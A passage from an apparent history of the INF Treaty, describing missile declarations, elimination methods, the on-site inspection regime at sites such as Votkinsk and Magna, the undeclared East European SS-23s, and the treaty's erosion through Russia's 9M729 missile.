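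Stored missiles were harder to count than deployed ones because satellites could photograph bases but not the insides of warehouses. According to the Arms Control Association, 430 American and 979 Soviet missiles, about half of what each side declared, were in storage or otherwise not deployed. One depot at Kolosovo, in Soviet Belorussia, held 144 SS-20s. The Soviet list also included 36 SS-20s still "in various stages of manufacture" at the Votkinsk factory, west of the Urals.

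By signing, each government vouched only for its own figures. It also had to send updated figures within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force and every six months after that. The site figures in the memorandum add up to 200 SS-23s and 170 SS-4s, but the Soviet Union eventually destroyed 239 SS-23s and 149 SS-4s.

The two sides also needed rules on what counted as one missile. Armies often store ballistic missiles in separate sections called stages, each with its own motor, so the longest stage counted as a complete missile. A canister for an intermediate-range ballistic missile counted as a missile unless its owner could show that it was empty. Every SS-20 counted as carrying three warheads, however many it actually carried. An inspector could apply most of these rules by looking and measuring, without judging what the other side intended.

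Range was harder to define. The treaty defined a ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance its owner had tested it to, and a cruise missile's as the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out. But the treaty listed the existing types by name, so the test-range rule applied only to ballistic missiles not on the list. The ban could therefore cover the SS-23 despite its short test range.

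### From the bases to the elimination sites

From 1 June 1988, every INF missile had to be at a declared location or in transit between two of them. A journey could take up to 25 days. The owner had to report it within 48 hours of the missile's arrival, giving the missile's location for at least one point in every four days of travel. A missile found anywhere else was a breach of the treaty, whatever the explanation.

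The shorter-range missiles went first. Each side had 90 days to move its deployed missiles and all their launchers to elimination sites, and a year to move those in storage. The missiles and launchers had to go to sites at least 1,000 kilometres apart, which made it harder to put a working system back together. The Soviet Union sent the missiles to Saryozek in Kazakhstan and the launchers to Stan'kovo in Belorussia, more than 3,500 kilometres away.

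The treaty required both countries to remove intermediate-range missiles from their deployment areas in complete units: a Pershing II battery, a flight of ground-launched cruise missiles, or an SS-20 regiment of two or three battalions. Neither country could therefore take a few missiles from each unit and leave all its units able to fire.

The SS-20's three warheads posed a problem of timing in the final months. If both sides had destroyed their missiles at the same rate, Moscow would have held more warheads until the last day. The treaty therefore set ceilings that both sides had to meet by 1 November 1990, 29 months after it took effect. Neither could keep deployed launchers for more than 171 warheads, or keep intermediate-range missiles, deployed or stored, that carried more than 200. For a force made up only of SS-20s, this meant

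171 ÷ 3 = 57 launchers

200 ÷ 3 = 66 missiles, rounded down.

The Soviet Union thus had to destroy at least 588 of its 654 SS-20s (90 per cent) by that date. The United States had to destroy 477 of its 677 intermediate-range missiles (70 per cent).

Another clause, which in practice affected only the United States, barred ballistic missiles from making up a larger share of a country's remaining force than they had in November 1987. For the United States that share was 36 per cent, so if it kept 200 missiles, no more than 71 could be Pershing IIs. Washington therefore could not scrap its slow cruise missiles first and keep the Pershing IIs, which Moscow feared most, until the end.

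Both sides kept a good part of their missiles until late in the process. According to Harahan, by mid-1990 the Soviet Union had destroyed 454 SS-20s, while the United States had destroyed 106 of its 234 Pershing IIs and 220 of its 443 GLCMs. The United States destroyed more than half of the Pershing IIs in the final year. A cautious government had reason to do this, since it would still have some missiles if the other side stopped.

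### Burning, crushing and cutting

The protocol on elimination was meant to let inspectors from the other side tell exactly what the crews were destroying, and to ensure that nobody could restore it. The inspectors watched the work and signed a report on it.

Crews burned or blew up the stages of solid-fuel ballistic missiles and crushed what was left of the nozzles and motor casings. The old liquid-fuel SS-4s and SS-5s were mostly empty metal tanks once drained, and crews cut them in half. They sawed cruise missiles in half lengthwise and cut off the wings and tail. The protocol required most of these cuts to be made away from the assembly joints, where a mechanic could have bolted the parts back together.

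American crews had to cut each launcher's chassis into two roughly equal pieces. Soviet crews removed the firing equipment from an SS-20 launcher and then had to cut only 78 centimetres off the chassis behind the rear axle, which left a usable heavy truck, presumably for civilian work. At the bases, crews demolished the launcher shelters and dug up or blew up the foundations, then left the remains in view of satellites for six months or until inspectors had visited.

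Each side could also destroy up to 100 intermediate-range missiles by firing them, but only in the first six months. The rules were meant to prevent either side from using these launches as flight tests. The launching country could not collect data from the missile, apart from what it needed for safety, or use it as a target for missile defences, and it had to wait at least six hours between launches. Crews who burned stages on the ground could not fit them with measuring instruments either. The Soviet Union fired 72 SS-20s from Chita and Kansk, in Siberia, and the United States fired none.

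The Soviet Union destroyed its first SS-20s on 22 July 1988 at Kapustin Yar, a missile range in southern Russia. The United States began on 8 September at the Longhorn Army Ammunition Plant in Texas. Crews there bolted two Pershing IA stages to a stand and ignited them in front of Soviet inspectors, about a hundred journalists and Vice President George Bush.

| Missile | Destroyed | Main site for the missiles | Last one destroyed |
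|---|---|---|---|
| Pershing II | 234 | Longhorn, Texas; Pueblo, Colorado | 6 May 1991 |
| GLCM | 443 | Davis-Monthan, Arizona | 1 May 1991 |
| Pershing IA | 169 | Longhorn, Texas | 6 July 1989 |
| **United States** | **846** | | |
| SS-20 | 654 | Kapustin Yar; Chita and Kansk (by launching) | 12 May 1991 |
| SS-4 | 149 | Lesnaya, Belorussia | 22 May 1990 |
| SS-5 | 6 | Lesnaya, Belorussia | 16 August 1989 |
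| SSC-X-4 | 80 | Jelgava, Latvia | by mid-1989 |
| SS-12 | 718 | Saryozek, Kazakhstan | 25 July 1989 |
| SS-23 | 239 | Saryozek, Kazakhstan | 27 October 1989 |
| **Soviet Union** | **1,846** | | |

These figures and dates come from Harahan, though the U.S. State Department says the last SS-20 missile was destroyed a day earlier. The Soviet Union then destroyed its last SS-20 launchers at Sarny, in Ukraine, on 28 May 1991, a few days before the deadline. Each side could keep up to 15 missiles for display, with the propellant removed.

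The best available cost figure covers only inspection. American officials first estimated that sending inspectors abroad and escorting Soviet ones at home would take up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. The army and air force destroyed the missiles, so that cost was additional.

The count also left out missiles of this range that other countries owned. The Arms Control Association reports that Germany, Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic destroyed theirs in the 1990s. Slovakia followed in 2000, and Bulgaria, with American funding, became the last country in Eastern Europe to do so in 2002.

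### Why the Soviet Union destroyed more

The Soviet Union destroyed 1,000 more missiles than the United States because it had more. Most of the difference was in the shorter-range group, where it destroyed 957 missiles and the United States destroyed 169 old Pershing IAs. The gap was 788 in that group and 212 in the intermediate-range group. The difference in warheads was larger because each SS-20 could carry three. The Soviet missiles could have carried 3,154 warheads in total, and the American ones 846.

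Since 1979 NATO had demanded equal ceilings, meaning that each side had to end up with the same number of missiles, however many it had started with. If each had destroyed 846, the Soviet Union would have kept 1,000 and the United States none, and Washington would not have signed. Moscow's 1983 offer of "equal reductions" had failed for the same reason.

Moscow accepted equal results despite having far more missiles to give up, partly because many of the extra missiles were spares. In November 1987 the Soviet Union had 926 shorter-range missiles but only 237 launchers for them, almost four missiles per launcher. Spares are of little use once their launchers are gone. The SS-4s and SS-5s were obsolete, and the SSC-X-4s had never entered service. The total of 1,846 therefore overstates what the Soviet armed forces gave up, although the 405 deployed SS-20s and the new SS-23s were a real loss.

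The treaty also benefited Moscow by cancelling 208 ground-launched cruise missiles that the United States still planned to deploy in Europe, according to the Arms Control Association. The count of destroyed missiles leaves these out. Moscow had a political reason to accept the treaty too, since Gorbachev hoped it would lead to a larger bargain.

### What happened to the warheads

The treaty did not require either government to dismantle any nuclear warheads. The protocol let the owner remove the nuclear device and guidance parts before a missile reached the elimination site. Inspectors therefore watched crews crush a front section that no longer had the nuclear device inside. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the owners could adapt the warheads for other weapons that the treaty did not cover.

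Secrecy was probably the main reason the treaty did not require the warheads to be destroyed. An inspector can confirm that a missile is gone by watching it burn, but if he watches technicians take a warhead apart, he may learn how it works. The Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit: Warheads to Survive Treaty's Ratification* described a group of American and Soviet scientists who had been meeting almost monthly since February 1987 to look for ways to make warhead materials harmless. Jeremy Stone, who ran the project on the American side, said secrecy about weapon designs in both countries had slowed their progress.

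Disposing of the uranium and plutonium was also a problem. The scientists could turn them into reactor fuel, seal them in glass and bury them, drop them in the ocean or send them into space, but every option had drawbacks. Earlier American administrations, for example, had banned weapons-grade plutonium from commercial power plants because they feared that terrorists might get it. The treaty would have taken much longer to conclude if the two sides had been required to solve all this first.

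Each side had feared the speed and reach of the other's missiles, and a warhead stored in a depot in Texas threatens no one at short notice. But both countries kept the warheads, arguably the most dangerous part of each weapon. This is a more serious shortcoming for anyone who mainly wanted fewer nuclear weapons, since the treaty did not itself reduce the number of warheads.

The history of the W84, the GLCM's warhead, shows how long such a weapon can last. The United States built about 400 of them, and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists points out that they were redundant before production ended in 1988. Some 380 were still in storage, awaiting dismantlement or reuse, when the government announced, after 2000, that it had begun to take them apart. Leone (2018), in *Existing Nuke Warheads Might Fit Bill for New INF-Range Missile, Ex-Officials Say*, reported that former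 officials saw the W84 as a possible warhead for a new missile once the United States left the treaty.

The American warheads for West Germany's 72 Pershing IA missiles needed a special clause. Without naming West Germany, the protocol on elimination says that in the last fifteen days of the elimination period a country must withdraw and destroy any re-entry vehicles (the casings that protect warheads on their way down) that it has released from "existing programs of cooperation". This let the United States deal with its part of the German missiles while keeping the missiles themselves out of the treaty.

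### What could be rebuilt

To rebuild its missile force, a country would have needed designs, factories, flight tests, trained crews, bases and warheads. Elimination did not remove the designs or warheads, and it disrupted the crews and bases most. Whole batteries and regiments lost their weapons, crews also destroyed the training missiles and launchers, and the training centres had to stop work on these systems. An army can train new crews, but this takes time, and the exercises are hard to hide.

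The Soviet Union had to close 130 sites and the United States 31. In June 1990, American inspectors at Zasimovichi, in Belorussia, stood on the rubble of a launch pad. The land stayed in use, since the treaty let a country convert an old base to hold missiles the treaty did not ban, with 30 days' notice. For the United States, the political obstacle to returning its missiles was probably greater than the physical one. They had been in allied countries, and putting them back would have meant asking those governments to repeat the 1983 fight over deployment.

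The treaty was weaker on factories. It banned production of the missiles, their stages and their launchers, but it did not require either side to demolish a plant. The Votkinsk plant, which had made the SS-20, went on assembling a longer-range missile with a stage that looked like one of the SS-20's. The treaty allowed this as long as the two stages were not interchangeable and the new missile had only one such look-alike stage. The SS-20 had two stages, so a factory that could make look-alikes of both might have hidden production of the whole missile. Because of this risk, the Americans wanted permanent inspectors at the plant's gate.

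The ban on flight tests covered part of this gap. No general would rely on a new ballistic missile that had never flown, and each side could watch the other's tests from outside its territory. A country could still withdraw from the treaty with six months' notice, then test and build in the open.

Cruise missiles were the easiest of the banned missiles to bring back. The treaty did not cover sea-launched or air-launched missiles, so both countries kept engineers, production lines and test programmes for similar weapons. To restore a ground-launched version, they mainly needed a new launcher and crews to operate it. The United States later accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile.

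## How on-site inspection worked

Inspectors watched crews burn and saw up missiles to confirm that the declared ones were gone. They also had to find out whether the declarations were honest, whether closed bases stayed closed, and whether a factory that still made similar missiles was secretly making banned ones. Neither government had much experience with such inspections. The Stockholm agreement on military exercises had led to only five inspections in 1987, one of them American. Harahan writes that the two countries had the right to more than 340 inspections in the INF Treaty's first full year.

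Reagan ordered the creation of an On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988. It began with about 40 people under Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, a Russian speaker who had been an army attaché in Moscow. The agency also had to escort Soviet officers around American bases, so the FBI director chose one of the agency's deputy directors, who handled counterintelligence. On the Soviet side, General Major Vladimir Medvedev ran the inspections from the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centre, an office in the Defence Ministry with a satellite link to a matching office in the State Department. The two centres exchanged every declaration and notice the treaty required, using more than three dozen standard message formats.

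### Declared sites only

Inspectors could visit only places on the declared lists. The United States had originally proposed a broader verification plan, presented with its draft treaty in March 1987, that included short-notice visits to almost any place where it suspected a hidden missile. American governments had been proposing on-site inspection for more than thirty years, but Soviet governments had nearly always refused, so Washington had never had to think hard about receiving inspectors itself. By July 1987 Moscow had agreed in principle to exchange data, let observers watch the destruction, and open its missile sites. That summer Soviet officials also signalled that they could accept inspection anywhere, as long as the same rule applied to American territory and bases abroad.

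In late August the United States withdrew its demand for access to any suspect site, and in September the negotiators turned to a system based on declared sites. Most of the objections to the demand had come from Americans. Intelligence agencies and Pentagon officials did not want Soviet officers demanding entry to secret installations that had nothing to do with INF missiles, and defence companies did not want them in private factories. West European governments would also have had to admit Soviet inspectors.

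Officials defended the change by pointing out that the two sides were now discussing a total ban. Under the Reykjavik formula, an inspector who found a missile would have had to work out whether it was one of the permitted ones. Under a total ban, any missile found anywhere after the elimination period was a violation. This simplified counting, but it did not solve the problem of a missile in an undeclared building. Lajoie, who was running the inspection system, said in 1988 that "it's not an anytime/anywhere regime".

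### The five kinds of inspection

The treaty set up five kinds of inspection. Baseline inspections checked each side's initial declarations. Elimination inspections covered the destruction of the missiles, and close-out inspections confirmed that a base had stopped all work on INF missiles. Short-notice inspections, also called quota inspections because the treaty limited their number, let each side check current and former sites. Portal monitoring kept a resident team of inspectors at the gate of one factory in each country.

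| Inspection | When | Largest team | Time on site | By the US | By the USSR or Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30 to 90 days after the treaty took effect | 10 | 24 hours | 117 | 34 |
| Close-out | within 60 days of a site's scheduled closing | 10 | 24 hours | 100 | 27 |
| Elimination | whenever the owner destroyed missiles | 20 | until the work ended | 137 | 109 |
| Short-notice | any time for 13 years, within a quota | 10 | 24 hours | 105 | 105 |
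| Portal monitoring | up to 13 years | 30 | continuous | 290 | 279 |

By June 1994, American teams had made 459 visits and Soviet or Russian teams 275, not counting portal monitoring, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994). The Americans had far more sites to visit, since the Soviet Union had declared about four times as many. The figures for portal monitoring are hard to compare with the others because monitoring at the gates was continuous, and the agency had to decide what to count as one inspection.

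Harahan gives slightly different totals, with 114 American and 31 Soviet baseline inspections. He counts 133 American and 31 Soviet close-outs up to the summer of 1991, more than the agency's later record shows for a longer period. A baseline visit to a site that had already closed also served as its close-out, which may explain part of the gap.

The baseline inspections were the busiest part of the effort. Each country could keep 200 inspectors on an approved list, and the United States formed twenty teams of ten, each with at least two Russian speakers. Between 1 July and 29 August 1988, the teams had to inspect every declared site except the Votkinsk factory, where the resident team was posted instead. At times fewer than 15 of the agency's 120 staff were in Washington. The first team landed in Moscow on 1 July and asked to see Rechitsa, an SS-20 base in Belorussia. Its leader, Lieutenant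 Colonel Lawrence Kelley, was satisfied after about eight of the 24 hours allowed.

Inspectors needed reliable measurements of what they were counting, so that they did not have to depend on dimensions supplied by the other side. A separate American team went to six Soviet elimination sites and randomly picked one missile, one launcher and one piece of support equipment of each type. It measured and weighed them, and every later team used its figures. A Soviet team did the same with the American missiles.

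Close-out inspections were simpler in principle, but some of the bases were very remote. In the autumn of 1988 Lieutenant Colonel Nicholas Troyan's team crossed the Pacific, watched the Soviets destroy SS-12s in Kazakhstan and launch SS-20s in Siberia, and then spent 24 hours at a closed SS-12 base near the Soviet Pacific coast. The trip covered 37,000 kilometres in five weeks.

### A short-notice inspection, hour by hour

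After 1989, an American team might have wanted to visit a former SS-20 base in the western Soviet Union that now housed SS-25s. These were mobile intercontinental missiles with a range of 10,500 kilometres, well beyond the treaty's upper limit.

The American risk reduction centre notified its Soviet counterpart at least 16 hours before an inspection team was due in Moscow. The message gave the arrival time, the names of the inspectors and aircrew, and the time at which the team would say where it was going, but not the destination. Soviet escorts and an official from the American embassy met the aircraft. The escorts checked the team's equipment, which by later agreement included measuring tapes, scales, a compass, flashlights, two Polaroid cameras, tamper-proof seals and a neutron detector.

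Between 4 and 24 hours after the team's scheduled arrival, its leader named the base to be inspected and gave its coordinates. Within an hour of that, the base had to stop removing missiles, launchers and support equipment from the site. The hosts had nine hours from the naming of the base to get the team there. Both countries used military or government aircraft because the distances were too great to meet the deadline by road and rail.

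After a briefing of up to one hour, the 24-hour inspection begins. Inspectors can guard the exits, walk the perimeter and stop any vehicle big enough to carry a missile. The treaty's inspection protocol lets them look into any building, container or vehicle at least as large as the smallest banned item. They can't enter smaller rooms, or larger rooms whose doors are too narrow for a missile. If the hosts have covered a large object, they must satisfy the inspectors that it isn't a missile, for instance by lifting part of the covering.

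The SS-25s at this base are difficult to inspect because they sit inside sealed launch canisters that could also hold an SS-20. The inspectors may not open the canisters, so they set up the neutron detector outside each one while the escorts watch. The plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons, and some of them pass through the missile's casing and the canister wall. An SS-25 had one warhead and an SS-20 had three, so the readings should differ. In the summer of 1989, an American team visited one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base to record benchmark readings, which both sides confirmed. A missile passes if its reading is within 50 per cent of the SS-25 benchmark. If the warheads were alike, three of them would give off about three times as many neutrons as one, far outside that margin.

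When a reading fell outside the margin, the hosts had to open the canister. Even if every reading was within the margin, the inspectors could pick one canister at random and look inside. This extra check mattered because the treaty banned missiles but the detector measured warheads, so an SS-20 carrying a single warhead might have passed the neutron test.

If something still puzzles the team, its leader can ask for an explanation, and then for a photograph. A member of the host's escort takes the picture with the inspectors' own Polaroid, which produces a print for each side on the spot. The two sides then have four hours to complete a factual report in English and Russian. Both team leaders sign it, each keeps a copy, and the visitors return to Moscow and fly home within 24 hours. With every stage at its limit, and with 16 hours' notice at the start, the sequence takes

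16 + 24 + 9 + 1 + 24 + 4 = 78 hours.

The treaty allowed an extension of eight hours if the escort agreed, but nobody used one in the first three years.

### The odds of finding a hidden missile

Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five. That comes to

(3 × 20) + (5 × 15) + (5 × 10) = 185.

By June 1994 each country had used its full allowance for six years, so both columns of the table show 105. No more than half of a year's visits could take place in any one allied country. This limit particularly protected West Germany, where a large share of the American missiles had been based.

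If the Soviet Union had kept a missile hidden at one of its 130 sites, American teams choosing 20 different sites at random in a year would have had a 20 ÷ 130, or about 15 per cent, chance of visiting the right one. Over the full 13 years, with the declining quota, the chance of at least one visit was about 78 per cent. Hiding missiles at five sites would have been much riskier, since the teams would have had about a 57 per cent chance of reaching at least one of them in the first year. A force large enough to matter in a war would probably have needed several sites and regular training, so the quota deterred militarily useful violations better than token ones.

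These figures slightly overstate how well the system worked, because they assume that the missile stays put and that the inspectors recognise it. At least 20 hours before the team named the site it would visit, Soviet commanders would have known that an inspection was coming. They could have moved a hidden missile in that time, but they would have had to do so at every site hiding one whenever an American team was due, and satellites might have seen the trucks.

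The larger weakness was that a careful violator would hide missiles away from the listed sites, where inspectors had no chance of finding them. There the United States had to depend on national technical means, its own satellites and other sensors. The treaty made satellite monitoring somewhat easier. For the first three years, each side could ask the other, up to six times a year, to open the shelters at a base for longer-range mobile missiles, roll the missiles out within six hours and leave them in view until twelve hours after the request. In practice only the Soviet Union had such bases, and the rule covered SS-25 bases that inspectors could not visit because they had never held INF missiles.

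The inspection system also had a gap at factories. Baseline and short-notice inspections did not cover the plants that produced the missiles, and permanent monitoring could apply only to plants that assembled ballistic missiles, so no inspectors were stationed at factories making cruise missiles.

### Watching the gate at Votkinsk

The Votkinsk Machine Building Plant is in a town of about 100,000 people west of the Urals, roughly 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. The Soviet government had closed the town to foreigners. Workers at the plant had assembled the SS-12, the SS-20 and the SS-23, and they were still making the SS-25, the permitted missile with the look-alike stage. The SS-25's canister was similar to the SS-20's in size and weight, and the railcars that carried the two missiles out of the plant were similar too. Satellite images could show a long railcar leaving Votkinsk, but not which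 missile was inside.

The first stages of the SS-20 and SS-25 looked alike, but their upper stages differed. The SS-25 had a third stage, and its second stage was 3.07 metres long, against 2.87 metres for the SS-20's. Anyone who could measure the second stage inside a closed canister could use that 20-centimetre difference to tell the missiles apart.

Colonel Douglas Englund brought the first American team to the plant on 2 July 1988. The inspectors were never allowed inside. From a compound of about two and a half acres, some 50 yards from the main exit, they watched the road and railway around the clock and patrolled a 4.7-kilometre perimeter. Military officers led the team, but after the first weeks the Hughes Technical Services Company supplied most of the inspectors, up to 23 of the 30. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived in 1991, told Harahan that the 30 people living there had to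 ask a full day ahead for permission to leave the compound and often did not get it.

Inspectors checked larger departing vehicles more intrusively. Infrared beams measured the outline of road and rail traffic, and inspectors then used tapes to measure any railcar long enough to hold an INF missile. The treaty also allowed both sides to install scales, but the Americans decided not to use them at Votkinsk, perhaps because weighing would have done little to distinguish two canisters of similar weight. Eight times a year, the Americans could choose a canister and have its end opened to look inside.

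A rule like this works mainly by making the plant's managers uncertain. If Votkinsk had sent out a hypothetical 80 missiles a year and one had been a disguised SS-20, eight random openings would have had a 10 per cent chance of catching it. With ten disguised SS-20s among the 80, the chance of catching at least one would have been roughly two in three.

The United States relied on an X-ray system called CargoScan to check every missile. A cable pulled the railcar slowly through a building where an accelerator fired X-rays through the canister to a detector on the far side. Inspectors then measured the length and diameter of the second stage from the image. The United States did not consider its monitoring of the plant complete without this system. The treaty required the host to make it possible to set up a permanent monitoring system within six months. The X-ray equipment took far longer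 because Soviet officials had to approve the technical documents, Soviet engineers had to put up the building, and the Americans had to ship and test the machinery. The last parts were not in place until January 1990, about nineteen months after the treaty took effect.

### The dispute of March 1990

In late February 1990, Soviet officials at Votkinsk objected to how the X-ray system would operate. They wanted to settle where the magnetic tapes would be stored, how the two sides would run the equipment together, and whether the X-rays were safe. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, replied that the treaty and an agreement signed the previous December already gave him the right to use it.

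On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The inspectors measured it by hand, and Peterson asked to scan it. The Soviet side refused, and by agreement the car went into a closed building inside the American compound, where the inspectors kept it under constant watch while the two governments argued. It stayed there until the evening of 9 March, when plant officials announced that it was leaving and that more railcars would follow without scans. Peterson declared that they were denying the United States its treaty rights. He had photographs taken and asked the Soviet side to open the canister, which it did. Two more missiles left the same day after only manual checks.

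James Baker, the American secretary of state, protested to Shevardnadze, and each government sent a delegation to Votkinsk. After five days they agreed on technical changes that met the Soviet concerns without weakening the measurement. The system was in use by the end of the month.

The opened canister suggests that the Soviets were not trying to slip banned missiles past the inspectors. A government hiding an SS-20 would hardly have let the Americans look into the car they had been guarding for nine days. The question about the tapes suggests that the Soviets wanted to protect the design of the SS-25. It was among their newest strategic missiles, and an X-ray of it might show an American engineer much more than the length of one stage. The same image that proved the missile was legal could help somebody copy it or plan against it. Arms control theorists have since tried to model this conflict.

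The disagreement also showed how the treaty's separate methods supported each other. Without the X-ray, the inspectors still had the tape measure, the camera and the right to look inside, so they could be fairly sure about the first railcar. They had less evidence about the next two.

### The price at Magna

Under the treaty, a country that made no new missile resembling its banned ones had to open a plant that had formerly made INF missiles to inspectors. The United States made no new missile resembling the Pershing II, so it named Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, Utah, which had produced Pershing II rocket motors until June 1987. It was the first American defence plant to come under continuous inspection by Soviet officers.

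Magna was a working factory, with 400 to 500 vehicles leaving in an average week. The company put up two miles of double fencing around 185 acres, and the government built a special exit road. Any vehicle large enough to carry the first stage of a Pershing II had to use that road. Soviet inspectors then used a tape and a measuring rod to check whether the load was longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres. The two sides cut the length limit to 3.25 metres in December 1989. The Soviet Union had the same right as the United States to install X-ray equipment, but chose not to.

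The Americans worried about what else the inspectors might learn, because the larger Hercules complex also produced motors for the MX, Trident and Midgetman missiles, which the treaty did not cover. All employees received training on the treaty and on security precautions. The company was unhappy at first, and Lajoie later thanked it for its cooperation after what Harahan calls a difficult start. American escorts accompanied the Soviet inspectors to sports events, service clubs and churches, but did not let them visit private homes.

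Because inspection was reciprocal, plant managers, escorts and negotiators all knew that any restriction at Magna might reappear at Votkinsk, which discouraged petty restrictions. Englund and his fellow commander, Colonel George Connell, flew to Utah to find out how the Soviet inspectors were living before going back to argue in Russia. American officials who wanted more access to the Soviet plant also had to consider what they would be granting Soviet officers in return.

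The inspection protocol limited what inspectors could learn. They could examine a missile only from the outside, though they could use tape measures. They could bring only equipment that the hosts had cleared, and their escorts decided how they travelled. The confidentiality rule required inspectors to get permission only from the party that had sent them before disclosing what they had learned, so they could still tell their own intelligence services.

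The Soviet Union probably revealed more in total than the United States. It had many more sites, most of them in places no American had been able to enter, and it had treated the location and size of its forces as a state secret. It handed over maps of its bases, let American officers walk around them, and disclosed the neutron readings of two types of missile. Lajoie said in 1988 that the inspections had given the American government more knowledge of Soviet forces and more confidence in the treaty.

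### Settling disputes

Routine problems went to the Special Verification Commission, a joint body that first met in Geneva on 6 June 1988. It had one delegation from each country and no neutral chairman, and could settle a question only if both sides agreed. When an inspector's question remained open after a visit, the inspection report recorded it, along with any photographs, and either government could raise it in Geneva.

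The commission's most useful work was to fill in what the treaty had left vague. The negotiators had agreed to inspections without settling every detail of equipment and travel, and inspections began under provisional rules, which the two sides applied for a year and a half. On 21 December 1989 the commission's two representatives signed a long memorandum of agreement covering the neutron measurements, the equipment, the monitoring at both factories and the transport of inspectors. The argument over the X-rays began about two months later, even though the memorandum covered the equipment in detail, and the foreign ministers had to step in to end it.

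After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States had to deal with several governments. Six of the new states had sites that inspectors could visit, and Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took an active part in the inspections and the commission. Inspection teams gained new points of entry at Minsk, Kiev and Almaty, and the On-Site Inspection Agency reported that the break-up had not interrupted its work.

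### The SS-23s nobody had declared

The most awkward discovery of the period came outside the inspections. In 1990, after communist rule had collapsed in much of Eastern Europe, East Germany disclosed that its army had SS-23s, and it emerged that Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had them too. The Soviet declarations had not listed these missiles, which numbered several dozen in all.

Moscow replied that the missiles belonged to its allies because it had handed them over before the treaty was signed. The treaty's wording gave this some support, since the data annex listed missiles "possessed by the Parties", and the only parties were the United States and the Soviet Union. Moscow's argument also matched the American position on West Germany's Pershing IAs.

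But both sides had known about the West German missiles during the negotiations, and Moscow had been able to hold out for Kohl's promise to scrap them. Nobody had told the Americans about the East European SS-23s, so they could not ask for a similar promise. Washington also wanted to know whether the Soviet Union had kept nuclear warheads for the SS-23s, as the United States had for the Pershing IAs. If it had, the clause on "existing programs of cooperation" would have obliged Moscow to withdraw and destroy its part of them. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency sent Congress a special report on the matter in September 1991.

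American inspectors visited East Germany and Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1988 and checked the Soviet bases there, but they had no right to enter those countries' own army depots. Bulgaria, where the Soviet Union had declared no INF sites, was outside the inspection system. Every number the inspectors checked could therefore have been correct without including the missiles held by these three countries.

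## How the ban ended, 2001 to 2026

The right to inspect lapsed on 31 May 2001, thirteen years after the treaty took effect. The ban itself had no end date, so Russia, the United States and the other former Soviet states still could not own, build or test INF missiles. The Special Verification Commission could still meet. Satellite monitoring continued, but American inspectors could no longer name a Russian base and be taken there within nine hours.

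By March 2005 Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, had sounded out his American counterpart, Donald Rumsfeld, about a possible Russian withdrawal from the treaty, according to Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*, a collection of posts by weapons analysts. In February 2007 President Vladimir Putin complained in Munich that the treaty bound only Russia and the United States, while other countries were free to build the same missiles. General Yuri Baluyevsky, chief of the General Staff, said Russia was planning to withdraw and cited American missile defences in Europe as another reason. That October the two governments jointly invited other countries to accept the ban, but none did.

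The treaty's later years are a second test of the low-value thesis. If rivals give up weapons more readily when the weapons add little value, a ban should come under strain when the weapons begin to add more.

### What the missiles could do by the 2000s

In 1987 the INF missiles were mainly meant for nuclear strikes, and both countries had thousands of other nuclear weapons that could carry out most of those strikes. Better guidance later made long-range missiles useful with conventional warheads. A half-tonne conventional warhead wrecks a command post or a bridge only if it lands within a few metres, and cruise missiles could increasingly do this from more than 1,000 kilometres away. An army with such missiles could hit airfields and power stations far behind the front without starting a nuclear war, but the treaty banned conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones.

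Intercontinental nuclear missiles are no substitute here, because a government that wants to keep a war conventional can't use them. Ships and aircraft can do the job, but they are expensive and have other work. In the earlier formula for the worth of a country's own missiles,

V = (1 − c) × J + k,

the share c that other weapons could take over had fallen, and the cost k of diverting them had risen. The invented values for 1987 were J = 10, c = 0.8 and k = 1, which made V equal to 3. If c falls to 0.5 and k rises to 2, V is 5 + 2 = 7. A ban that brought Moscow a gain of 5 was a good bargain in the first case and a bad one in the second.

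The change mattered more to Russia because of geography. Iran, Pakistan, India, North Korea and China all had or were developing missiles in the banned range, and all are much closer to Russia than to the United States, whose neighbors Canada and Mexico had none. In *Statement of The Honorable Frank A. Rose* (2017), Rose, a former American assistant secretary of state for arms control, gave Congress further reasons why Russia might want such missiles. Mobile missiles are hard to destroy. By most estimates, the hunt for Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War did not destroy a single mobile launcher, and Russia has much more space to hide one. Rose also suspected rivalry within the armed forces, since the Russian navy and air force were buying cruise missiles of this range and the army may have wanted its own.

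For the United States, the change came mainly from China, which had never signed the treaty. By American estimates, the treaty would have banned at least 90 per cent of China's ground-based missiles. In 2016 China began deploying the DF-26, a ballistic missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres, which can reach the American bases on Guam. Under the treaty, the United States could respond only from ships, submarines and aircraft, which depended on ports and airfields that Chinese missiles threatened.

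### The 9M729

By the time Putin spoke in Munich, Russia had probably already begun to develop a banned missile. The fullest public account is *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a US statement to reporters in November 2018. Coats said the Novator design bureau had probably been secretly developing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, since the mid-2000s. Tests began late in that decade and finished by 2015.

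According to Coats, Russia used a legal exception to hide what it was doing. The treaty let countries test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. Russia first flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each flight could pass as legal on its own, but from the two together, the army knew it had a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia also tested some of the similar, permitted missiles that Novator was developing at the same site, which gave the programme some cover.

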